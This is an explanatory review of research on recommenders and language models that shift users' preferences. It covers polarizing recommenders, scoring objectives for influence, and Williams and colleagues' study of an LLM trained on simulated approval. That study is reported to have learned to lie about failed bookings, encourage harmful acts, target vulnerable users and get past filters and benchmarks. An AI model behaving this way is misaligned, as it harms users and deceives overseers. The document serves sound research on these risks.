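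A company would have to train and evaluate policies with a learned model of its users, which is less reliable than the true rules. When Carroll and colleagues did this, the learned model predicted a total of 7.17 for the unpenalized long-horizon policy, whose true total was 3.36, and 15.15 for the penalized policy, whose true total was 15.52. The model ranked the policies correctly but made the unpenalized, manipulative one look about twice as good as it was. Designers who checked the predicted total against a pass mark, rather than comparing policies, might approve a policy they should reject.

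The penalty also reduced engagement by about 30 percent, from 7.49 to 5.28, a slightly larger reduction than from using the myopic policy. It can discourage good changes too, such as a reader's growing interest in a subject that a random feed would rarely have shown them. Any list of safe shifts depends on which preferences are chosen as the standard.

### Polarizing users to earn more clicks

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines the difference between having an incentive to tamper with users and acting on it. User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender has an incentive to influence its users' opinions. The recommender "exploits" it if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences.

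In a simulation designed to look for exploitation, a recommender showed each user 30 political posts, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It earned 1 point per click and tracked how many posts from each source it had shown and how many the user had clicked. A strongly left-wing user clicked on left-wing posts 40 percent of the time and on the others 10 percent of the time. Seeing posts from the opposing side made users more likely to click on posts from their own side, up to a limit of 75 percent.

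Suppose six right-wing posts are enough to bring this user to the limit. Showing 30 left-wing posts would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Showing six right-wing posts and then 24 left-wing ones would get about 6 × 0.1 + 24 × 0.75 = 18.6.

A Q-learning recommender learned to gain by changing its users' preferences. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on left-wing and centrist posts, which revealed the user's leanings. It then showed mostly right-wing posts until the halfway point, though the user was unlikely to click on them, and mostly left-wing posts after that. It did the reverse with right-wing users. Centrists' preferences didn't change in response to what they saw, so it gave them what they already liked. It followed the same three phases with new users whose starting preferences had not occurred in training.

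This is stronger evidence of exploitation than drift alone, because the recommender gave up clicks early in the session only with users it could influence. Training a second recommender in a world without the polarizing effect would have tested Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition directly. They don't report doing this, but the centrist users serve as a partial comparison.

A crude alternative to the polarizing strategy recommended at random for the first ten posts, then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned similar rewards, but repeated training runs still led to the polarizing strategy. The alternative also showed users some opposing posts by chance, so its success doesn't prove that a policy with no polarizing effect would have done as well.

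The result depends on the assumption that seeing opposing views polarizes people. There is evidence for this, but field experiments that showed people more content from the other side have found both increases and decreases in polarization. The simulation shows what a learner will do if this effect exists and the learner can plan far enough ahead to use it.

Some safeguards against reward tampering don't work for recommenders. They require that the user's hidden opinions have no influence on what the system observes, but a recommender learns from clicks, which depend on those opinions. Designers could instead reward the recommender according to a frozen model of the user's tastes. Kasirzadeh and Evans object that such a model goes out of date. Someone who became interested in politics on their own would keep getting a feed based on their old interests.

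One proposal is to have one part of the system serve the user's interests without planning ahead, while other parts plan ahead on behalf of content creators or society. The part serving the user could then not make long-term plans that harm the user, but it also could not make plans that help them. The other parts would still affect what the user sees.

### Ignoring effects that pass through preferences

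Path-specific objectives keep long-term planning but remove part of the credit for it. Farquhar and colleagues call part of the world "delicate" if designers can't easily say what state it should be in and deliberate influence could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent still learns from what happens after its actions, but training scores each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have under some default action:

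score of an action = expected total reward if the agent takes the action, but preferences develop as they would under the default

In the job-application example, flattery beat honest help by 87 points to 70 because it changed the man's tastes. If the default is honest help, his tastes stay as they were, and flattery earns only 6 points in each of the ten sessions. Honest help then earns 70 points in total and flattery 60, so there is no longer a reason to flatter him.

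A path-specific objective removes an agent's reason to cause a change, but the agent can still take advantage of a change that happens anyway. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person is blocking the short route. The long route earns 1 point, and the short route earns 10, but the agent can open the short route by pushing the person into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person, while an agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, though, the agent with the path-specific objective takes the short route too. Similarly, an assistant trained this way would not try to make a user crave praise, but it might still flatter a user who already did.

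The designers must also choose a default. They can simulate a trusted policy, assume a rule for how preferences usually drift, or freeze preferences at their present state. Farquhar and colleagues tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' news feed by changing the score that the outer loop used to select recommenders. All three slowed the drift in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15 percent extra training time. Farquhar and colleagues had not classed user loyalty as delicate, so it changed as much as before, as they intended.

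Removing the incentive slowed the drift in the simulated users' preferences but didn't stop it. Even a random recommender caused some drift, because the users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Removing the incentive is enough only if the delicate part of the world is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at changing it rarely do harm. Farquhar and colleagues stress that nobody has a general way to prove this, and that several earlier safeguards rely on the same assumption without stating it.

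The simulation may understate the method's drawbacks, because its designers could calculate what would have happened under the default. On a real platform, nobody can observe how a person responds to a month of new recommendations while keeping the tastes they would have had under the old ones. Experiments alone can't determine this response once effects extend over several steps, so designers would have to rely on a simulation of their users and further assumptions. They would also give up some reward on purpose, like the agent that earned 1 point instead of 10.

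### Whether it happens on real platforms

*OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), by a team at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, describes a recommender for apps with 400 million daily users. Its training reward comes mainly from watch time. The system compares how long a person watched a video with how long they watched earlier videos of similar length. Videos that rank in the top quarter of their batch on this comparison count as +1, a "dislike" counts as −1, and training ignores the rest.

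The OneRec team argues that using real feedback avoids reward hacking, because there is no separate reward model whose mistakes the recommender could exploit. The argument holds for that kind of hacking, but it doesn't rule out that the recommender could gain by changing its users, because the feedback still comes from people it has influenced.

The reward covers one video at a time, which makes the training fairly myopic. It also compares each viewer's watch time with their own history, so a general rise in watch time would soon stop earning extra reward. But Kuaishou tested the new version against its predecessor over a week, on 5 percent of traffic, with total time in the app as a main measure. Time rose by 0.467 percent in the main app and 0.741 percent in a lighter version of the app. If the company keeps whichever version scores best on such tests, it is running an outer loop of the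 kind that revealed hidden incentives in the simulations.

The recommender also learns from users' responses to its own recommendations. In an earlier test on the main app, a version trained only on responses to the older system's recommendations reduced the number of videos people viewed by 0.9 percent. A version also trained on responses to its own recommendations increased the number by 0.7 percent. The team sees this as better alignment with users, and it may be, but these measures don't show whether the recommender has learned people's tastes or its users have changed to suit it.

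When the new version handled all requests for a test group, views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7 percent in the main app and 36.7 percent in the lighter one. Cluster density, which appears to track how similar the recommended videos are, rose by 11.7 and 7.9 percent. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* calls these trends concerning. They show that the feed changed, but the report contains no measurements of whether people's preferences changed.

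Two recent experiments on X, formerly Twitter, measured people's attitudes. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

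Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. A likely reason is that it had changed whom they followed. Newcomers to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, and those accounts would have stayed in their feeds if they switched back. By the end, their chronological feeds contained 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than those of similar users who had never switched. This may also explain why an earlier study on Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from turning the algorithm off. However, people had chosen their original feed themselves, and Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out that the two groups differed in some unmeasured way.

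The other experiment changed the order of posts within X's algorithmic feed. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to identify posts that expressed hostility toward political opponents or support for undemocratic practices. A browser extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others. The experiment lasted ten days, with the feed left unchanged for the first three, and 1,256 people completed it.

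Participants rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts made people 2.11 points warmer than a control group, and seeing more made them 2.48 points colder than a separate control group. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in American polarization. Most participants noticed no effect on their experience of X.

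These experiments are good evidence that ranking changes attitudes, and they are relevant to whether attitudes are stable in Farquhar and colleagues' sense. In the seven-week experiment, people's views on current events changed, but their party loyalties and feelings toward the other party didn't measurably change. A safeguard that only removes the incentive to change users would not prevent such side effects.

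Neither experiment shows a recommender exploiting an incentive. Piccardi and colleagues chose the new ranking themselves, so it is not evidence of what X's system had learned. Their changes had no significant effect on how often people visited, reposted or liked posts. This is weak evidence against the idea that a recommender gains engagement by making people more hostile, because the study was short and could have missed a small effect.

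X's algorithm raised engagement and changed attitudes at the same time, but one may not have caused the other. The posts it chose had received almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, so they may have been more engaging to begin with. The algorithm's political slant could come from the company's decisions or from which posts attract attention. An algorithm that maximized only immediate clicks could change people's views in the same way.

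To show exploitation, an investigator would have to find that users with changed attitudes bring the system more reward, and that training or selection favored the recommender for this reason. A platform could test the second point by developing two recommenders with the same reward, one that keeps the same users throughout and one that gets different users every day and so cannot gain from changing them. If the first changed attitudes more at the same level of accuracy, that would be strong evidence of exploitation.

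Kuaishou may soon have more reason to run such a test, because its team wants future versions of the recommender to optimize long-term value directly. That would reward the recommender for delayed effects that its current reward mostly leaves out.

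## Whose preferences count when the system can change them

A company that wants a recommender to serve its users' long-term interests has to decide which of a user's judgments counts, because a person may judge the same feed differently after a year of using it. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled this problem mathematically and compared eight ways of choosing. They found that each either rewards a system for changing people in ways they may not want or leaves it able to do almost nothing.

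### A model in which preferences can change

Reinforcement learning usually describes a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP, in which the agent's actions can change the state of the world but not the reward function that scores each step. Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change too. Their dynamic-reward MDP has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the outside world
- *Θ*, the possible cognitive states of the person
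- *A*, the actions open to the AI
- *T*(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*), the probability that action *a* leads to world state *s′* and cognitive state *θ′*
- *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the score that a person in cognitive state *θ* gives to that step

A person's cognitive state includes everything in them that affects their evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. A person in one state can score any event, even one that would happen while they were in a different state. For example, a nonsmoker can object to anyone selling them cigarettes in the future, even if by then they would want some.

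A policy is optimal for a cognitive state *θ* if it has the highest expected total score when *R*θ scores every step. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal for every cognitive state the person could reach. Designers then have to choose which state's scores to use.

Treating *θ* as part of the state and keeping a single reward function still requires choosing which preferences to score by. Carroll and colleagues argue that the most natural version scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment, which is one of the disputed choices. They prove that once any scoring rule is chosen, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP, provided the state includes the full history.

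In the model, designers know every version's scores. In practice they would have to estimate them from feedback, which reflects hunger, bias and mistakes as well as lasting values. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), an empirical study of moral preferences over time, found that methods based on people's choices are poor at identifying how and why those preferences change. But better estimates wouldn't remove the ambiguity, because it arises in the model even though designers know exactly what each version of a person wants.

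### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy content, even if he later becomes a conspiracy theorist. If the system shows him some anyway, he becomes one and wants more. If it then does nothing for one step, he returns to his original state. The two versions of Bob score the system's actions as follows.

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
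|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system runs for ten steps and Bob begins in his original state. Never showing the content is best for the original Bob, but always showing it is best for the converted Bob, so it is unclear which policy is right.

| Preferences used for scoring | Shows the content every time | Does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
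| Bob's at the start | 10 × (−100) = −1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 × 10 = 100 |

If each step is scored by Bob's preferences at the time, the system loses 100 points once for converting him and then gains 100 points a step. Scoring by his final preferences is worse, because the first exposure is then scored by the converted Bob's preferences and the original Bob's objection no longer counts. Converting him then scores higher even over a single step, with 100 points instead of 10. Only scoring by his initial preferences gives the system no incentive to convert him.

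The argument that the system should convert Bob because 800 points is better than 100 depends on two assumptions that philosophers dispute: that a point means the same to both Bobs, and that well-being adds up over time. Carroll and colleagues also construct a case where adding up scores favors influence, even though the person prefers inaction both before and after being influenced. The original person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, and the influenced person scores them at 25 and 20. Over ten steps, inaction earns 50 points. Influencing the person for nine steps and stopping at the tenth earns 185, only because the influenced person gives everything higher scores.

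Another objection is that the original Bob's score of −100 is not negative enough if he faces years as a conspiracy theorist. But if he can lower that score until it outweighs whatever the converted Bob stands to gain, the converted Bob can raise his own scores in response, and neither has a reason to stop.

We also can't tell from the payoffs that converting Bob is wrong. Carroll and colleagues give the same payoffs to Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch, and whom an AI trainer can nudge to exercise. She scores the nudge at −100 while tired and at +100 once she has energy. Many people would approve of this nudge, although it may be paternalistic. Any rule that uses only the payoffs has to treat Bob and Diana alike. This is a strong argument against a universal formula, but it depends on leaving out facts that distinguish the two cases, such as whether the content is true.

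### How initial preferences lock people in

Scoring by Bob's initial preferences protects him only if the system learns them before he becomes a conspiracy theorist. If he is already one, showing him conspiracy content ten times scores 1,000, and doing nothing scores −1,000. If he later lost interest, the system would score highest by converting him again. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Relearning his preferences every month wouldn't necessarily help, since the converted Bob would ask to stay as he is. Similarly, a therapy chatbot trained on what a new client approves of could encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the client would otherwise have come to question.

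Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, simulated a more gradual kind of lock-in among 1,000 people who each had a personal assistant. People's values moved toward whatever suited current social conditions, but also toward their assistant's picture of them, which reflected their past values. For one person in steadily changing conditions, values trail behind by

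lag in steps = (α + λ) / (λ*w*)

Here α is how strongly the assistant's picture pulls on the person, λ is how fast the assistant updates the picture, and *w* is how fast the person adapts to new conditions. At the simulation's default values of λ = 0.1 and *w* = 0.05, a person under no pull trails new conditions by 20 steps. A pull of 0.1 increases the lag to 40 steps, and a pull of 0.5 increases it to 120. If the assistant updates five times as fast, the lag at a pull of 0.5 drops to 40 steps.

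Tomašev and colleagues also simulated a sudden, extreme change in conditions. People under the weaker pull adapted quickly. Those under the stronger pull stayed badly adapted and kept using their assistants, because each assistant still agreed with its user.

Much of this follows from the assumptions that the assistants always pull people toward their past and that adapting to current conditions always counts as a benefit. Faster updating wouldn't protect Bob either, because after one exposure the assistant would soon learn that he wants conspiracy content and would help him get it.

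### A poet who would dislike being a poet

Scoring by initial preferences can even reward a system for changing those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. In their version, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He won't pursue poetry without encouragement, and he will dislike being a poet once he becomes one. A system that scores everything by his initial preferences will persuade him to become a poet and keep him one indefinitely, although he then scores each step at −10.

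Parfit considered whether people could judge their lives as a whole, from no particular point in time. He rejected this as a practical possibility because people always judge at some particular time. An AI assistant that weighs all of a person's possible selves would be attempting the same kind of judgment on that person's behalf.

Parfit's book discusses a theory that people should act on their present aims and give no special weight to their future ones. This roughly matches scoring by initial preferences. A rival theory says that people should do what will be best for them in the long run, but that theory doesn't settle which self decides what is best.

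Later philosophers disagree about whether the problem has a solution. Edna Ullmann-Margalit and L. A. Paul doubt that people can choose rationally when the choice will change the standards they judge it by. Richard Pettigrew proposes that people decide using a weighted average of the values of their past, present and future selves.

A simple version gives the original Bob a fixed share *q* of the weight and the converted Bob the rest. Each exposure is worth 100 − 200*q*, and each step of inaction is worth 110*q* − 100. Exposure scores higher unless the original Bob gets more than about 65 percent of the weight, so the result depends on the choice of *q*. Carroll and colleagues add that Bob's −100 may already include his opinion of how much a happy conspiracy theorist's wishes should count.

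### Changing how far ahead the system plans

Carroll and colleagues say that a scoring rule creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy changes how the person's preferences develop, compared with the system doing nothing. This definition includes side effects, so it is broader than the one used with causal influence diagrams. Designers might hope to avoid this incentive by limiting how far ahead a system plans.

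A longer planning horizon makes more kinds of influence possible and gives the system more time to benefit from them, as the job-application assistant did from flattery. Over *H* steps, converting Bob scores 100*H* − 200 points by his current preferences, while doing nothing scores 10*H*, so conversion scores higher once the system plans at least three steps ahead.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for situations with two cognitive states, no randomness and an irreversible change between the states. If the long-run average reward per step is higher after the change than it could be without it, scoring by current preferences creates an incentive for influence whenever the horizon is long enough. Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but his long-run averages of 100 and 10 create the same incentive.

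A shorter horizon can make things worse if the downsides of influence come late. Clickbait gets a click now but leads people to distrust the recommendations. A recommender that plans one step ahead will use clickbait, while one that plans further ahead may not. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a recommender that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also be able to learn how to make people addicted.

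The incentive to influence preferences can appear and then disappear as the planning horizon grows. In another constructed example, inaction earns 1 point per step. Influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, until the reward per step falls below zero.

| Steps planned ahead | Total for inaction | Total for influence |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 10 |
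| 15 | 15 | 19 |
| 16 | 16 | 15 |

The incentive exists only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a designer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would miss it.

### Eight objectives and their flaws

For each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare, the table shows what a system would do to Bob over ten steps if he starts in his original state.

| Objective | How it scores the system | Result for Bob | Main flaw |
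|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Converts him | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in a bad start, and pushes Derek into poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences they would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't help people improve on those preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
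| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but allows only policies that leave preferences developing as they would have without the system | Leaves him alone | Often permits little besides inaction |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step ahead | Leaves him alone, but would keep a converted Bob converted | Encourages clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Depends on the designers' choice | Someone has to make that choice, and the system may still change the person |
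| ParetoUD | By every self the person could become, all of whom must find the policy at least as good as inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

The examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail with real people. The natural shifts objective resembles the "safe shifts" used to score simulated recommenders.

Some existing training methods roughly match these objectives. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Chatbot training based on human ratings resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, since raters judge a reply after it has affected them. The same training resembles myopic reward if each whole reply counts as a step. These comparisons rely on idealized assumptions, such as that the system can infer a person's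 cognitive state from what it observes.

ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that

expected total by *R*θ under the policy ≥ expected total by *R*θ under inaction, for every *θ*

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one where switching to another passing policy could not make one self better off without making another worse off. The original Bob would veto any exposure, so only inaction passes.

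But ParetoUD allows some influence. In another example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Every version of Taylor agrees that staying undecided is worst, so an assistant may encourage either career.

Even when all of a person's selves prefer an outcome, the method used to reach it may be unacceptable. Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always drinks one less than his target. Under ParetoUD, an assistant would make him anxious enough about dehydration to raise his target to three, so that he drinks two. Carroll and colleagues find this case hard to assess. If manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, scaring Charlie could count as manipulation even though every version of him prefers the result to inaction. In the model, people can score outcomes but can't directly object to how their preferences changed.

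### A budget for influence

Requiring every self to agree is very restrictive, and Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction in real situations. They accept that AI systems will change people's preferences and propose limiting how much. At each step *t*, their method compares the person's expected preferences under the system's policy with those under a baseline policy:

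Δ(*t*) = distance between the two expected preference states

The sum of Δ(*t*) over all steps must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single Δ(*t*) may exceed a cap. Within these limits, the system pursues its best estimate of the person's well-being.

In Bob's case, let 0 stand for the original Bob and 1 for the converted Bob, use inaction as the baseline, and measure well-being by his current preferences. Ten exposures would use 10 units. With a budget of 2, the system can't gain by exposing him, because two exposures at the end bring the total to 80, compared with 100 for inaction. With a budget of 3 and a cap that allows full conversion, the system can do nothing for seven steps and use the last three to convert him, for a total of 170. Bob's safety can therefore depend on a small difference in the budget.

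A cap below 1 would rule out any plan that is certain to convert Bob. But the formula compares expected preferences, so the system could convert him with a probability of 0.3 at the first step, keep him converted if it succeeds, and otherwise leave him alone. This would satisfy a budget of 3 and a cap of 0.3, and it would earn 310 points on average. Across many users like Bob, the system would fully convert three in ten. Designers could close this loophole by limiting the change in each person's preferences instead of the average change.

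The budget does help with lock-in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but would change back without intervention, keeping him one uses up the budget. But it would also stop the trainer from helping Diana. Kanwal and Tran suggest choosing a baseline that suits the setting, such as comparing an educational system with a human tutor. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person is already on a harmful path, as with addiction. They also leave open how to measure the distance between preferences and how large the budget should be.

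Their other constraints use information that Bob's and Diana's payoffs leave out. One is that the system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences. This would count against showing Bob false conspiracy theories but not against nudging Diana to exercise. It is probably the most useful addition for these two cases, although it wouldn't prevent manipulation with true statements. Another requires that people endorse the result afterward, but this would not protect Bob, because the converted Bob approves of what happened.

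Users might also protect themselves by steering the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models an algorithm that maximizes engagement and users who can decide whether to start on an item but not how long they stay with it. Suppose a person who starts a tempting video watches for 30 minutes on average, but watches one they value more for only 10. They have to turn down the tempting video more than two thirds of the time before it yields less engagement than the other. This means giving up some enjoyment now, so it is worthwhile only if they plan far enough ahead.

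Shirali finds that a signal that takes a little extra effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, can greatly reduce how far ahead people need to plan. But the analysis assumes that people's interests stay fixed throughout a session. Bob would at first click to reject conspiracy content, but after one exposure he would no longer want to.

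## Language models trained on simulated user approval

A recommender can only choose among existing posts or videos, but a language model can write whatever is most likely to please the person it is talking to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models by rewarding them for the approval of simulated users. The models learned to encourage addictions, lie about failed bookings and agree with extreme political views. In one setting, a model learned to harm only the users who would reward it.

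The main model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, had 8 billion parameters and ordinary safety training, and is much weaker than today's assistants. The training method still matters because companies have reasons to use it. User ratings are free, whereas annotators must be paid, and training on user ratings may make a model suit individual users better. Williams and colleagues cite two chatbot companies that had already described training on their users' feedback.

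### The training loop

In each round, the model held 160 conversations with simulated users. A second language model played the user's part and rated every reply from 1 to 10, following a short description of what that user wanted. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. Training made the model more likely to give the replies in the first group and less likely to give those in the second, and the next round used the updated model. The training algorithm, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), suits this feedback because it learns from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs of replies to the same message.

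| Setting | Sub-settings | Turns per conversation | What the simulated users rated highly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 1 | Support for a harmful urge they already had |
| Booking assistance | 4 | 2 | A smooth booking with no errors |
| Advice on risky acts | 8 | 2 | Replies that felt good, especially after a risk had paid off |
| Politics | 4 | 1 | Agreement with their ideology |

Each of the 28 sub-settings covered one topic, such as gambling or hotel reservations. Another model wrote thousands of opening situations for each, about 128,000 in all. No situation came up twice in training, so the model being trained had to learn strategies that worked with new users. Williams and colleagues trained it until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the highest-rated version because a company would probably release that one.

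### What the model learned

Before training, the model behaved acceptably except in some of its advice on risky acts. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. Williams and colleagues had not expected this to happen so easily, because the method explores only by random sampling. The model had to produce a slightly more harmful reply by chance before a rating could reinforce it.

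After training, the model supported violence, theft and drug use in therapy-style conversations. One simulated user, a pharmacist addicted to lottery tickets, was thinking of selling medication from work to buy more tickets. The model called the plan clever, described it as borrowing rather than stealing, and advised her on how to avoid being noticed.

In the booking assistance task, every booking attempt failed, but only the model could see the error message. It learned to say that the booking had gone through, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to raise doubts about the trip. Its instructions said that users wouldn't know about an error unless the model mentioned it, which probably made the deception easier to learn. But they also told it not to give ticket details that hadn't come from a successful search or booking, so it broke its instructions when it invented them.

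The simulated users who asked for advice on risky acts had not tried them before and were unsure about them. After the model's first reply, another model estimated how likely the user was to go ahead, and a random draw weighted by that estimate decided whether they did. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation highly. Because training used the average rating for the whole conversation, the first reply was partly rewarded for those later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users took the risk. Williams and colleagues concede that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out well so reliably. Still, the experiment shows on a small scale that a model can gain a delayed payoff by changing what a user does, even within two turns.

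In politics, the model already tended to agree with users. After training, it agreed even with the most extreme views.

Harmful behavior also increased when Williams and colleagues trained Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the results aren't specific to Llama. They spent less effort tuning the training of these models and expect that more tuning would have made the behavior worse.

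### Singling out vulnerable users

In these experiments, all the simulated users rewarded harmful replies, which is least plausible in therapy conversations. Many people who ask for help with drinking would be unhappy with a chatbot that told them to drink. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with two kinds of users. Vulnerable users rated encouragement of the harmful act highly, and the others rated advice against it highly. The model also saw notes about each user, which suggested that vulnerable users were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions.

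The model learned to encourage harmful acts by vulnerable users and to give everyone else appropriate advice. This happened even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, and Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect would fade if the share were smaller. Treating the two groups differently earned higher ratings, because no single style of reply would have pleased both.

Such a model is hard to catch by checking conversations at random. Suppose it behaves harmfully with 90 percent of vulnerable users and never with anyone else. (The 90 percent is an assumption, not a result.) The share of harmful conversations is then

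0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018, or 1.8 percent

and the probability that a random check of 100 conversations finds none of them is

(1 − 0.018)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.16

The developer would have to check about 254 conversations to reduce the chance of missing the problem to 1 percent. If the developer knew who the vulnerable users were, two of their conversations would be enough.

The model learned to target vulnerable users even when the notes didn't describe them as gullible. In further experiments, Williams and colleagues made half the users vulnerable and changed the clues that identified them. In one version, the notes differed only in the user's favorite color, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the others. The model learned to target the users who liked red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suggest that describing someone as gullible may make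 a safety-trained model more careful at first.

In another version, both kinds of users sent identical first messages, so the model could tell them apart only by their later messages. It learned to behave harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users, but also in 20 percent of conversations with other users.

The color experiment limits what we can conclude about the model's understanding of people. Liking red has nothing to do with being easily led, so the model may have learned to give one kind of reply to one kind of note without predicting how anyone would react. The results show that the model learned to behave differently with different users, but not whether it was seeking approval or had picked up a large set of habits that happened to earn it.

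### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

Williams and colleagues found that continuing safety training alongside training on ratings did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety examples made up 75 percent of the training data. The safety examples came from two public collections that showed which replies people judged helpful and harmless. One likely reason they had little effect is that they contained nothing like the notes that marked a user as vulnerable, so the model could learn from both sources without much conflict.

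They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to identify harmful behavior
- a long list of principles for the judge to apply
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with everything above 2 removed
- the general instruction again, but with the removed conversations used as examples of what not to do

Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly the best and none solved the problem. It failed in different ways across settings. In therapy talk and politics, the judge removed most of the bad conversations, but the model still became harmful after training only on borderline cases that the judge considered harmless. If slightly more encouraging replies keep getting higher ratings, a model can apparently extend that trend to replies it never saw rewarded.

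In booking assistance and advice on risky acts, the judge missed much of the harmful behavior. Filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead. One simulated user wanted to fly to Bali and had mentioned being afraid of the monkeys at its temples. When the flight search failed, the model trained with filtering planned to suggest other dates or destinations with fewer monkeys, and it never mentioned the failed search. This is arguably worse than the lie, because a traveler with no ticket will eventually discover the lie but may never suspect the advice. The judge could see the failed search, and its instructions listed hiding an error as an example of deception.

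Standard tests were no better at revealing the problem. Williams and colleagues ran the trained models on two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxic language. Even models trained entirely on vulnerable users often scored about the same as they had before training. When 2 percent of the users in training were vulnerable, the therapy model's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's scores without making it much safer, so a developer who relied on the benchmarks would have thought the safety data had worked.

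Models carried the behavior over to new topics within a setting and sometimes to other settings. For example, the model trained to give advice on risky acts also lied about bookings. A change of topic therefore doesn't explain why the benchmarks missed the behavior. A better test would use the kinds of users and conversations from the model's training, but usually only the developer has access to those. An outside evaluator who doesn't know what marks a user as vulnerable may never trigger the behavior.

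### How the models justified their replies

Williams and colleagues also asked a trained model to write out its reasoning privately before it replied. They had trained this model on therapy conversations in which 10 percent of the users were vulnerable, and the training had not included written reasoning.

One test used two versions of the same simulated user, a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was afraid of falling asleep at work. In one, the notes described him as taking the chatbot's words as absolute truth. The model reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job and told him to take a small dose. In the other, the notes described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family. The model reasoned that a relapse would harm him and suggested exercise or meditation.

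The model's reasoning almost always justified its answers as good for the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues tried to rule out this justification with an invented user who had never taken methamphetamine, and whose notes said that thousands of doctors were certain it would kill him. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts. In one attempt, its reasoning dismissed the doctors as wrong, and in another it misread the notes as saying he would die without the drug. But when asked whether recommending drugs is ever excusable, the same model answered no.

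Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning, after the human habit of finding arguments for a conclusion one already favors. In rare cases the model instead wrote that it wanted control over the user. Such passages are weak evidence of what the model was pursuing. The model had been instructed to keep asking itself why it wanted each goal until it reached the root of its motivation, so it would have stated a motive whether or not one guided its replies. A model's written reasoning can also differ from whatever determines its reply.

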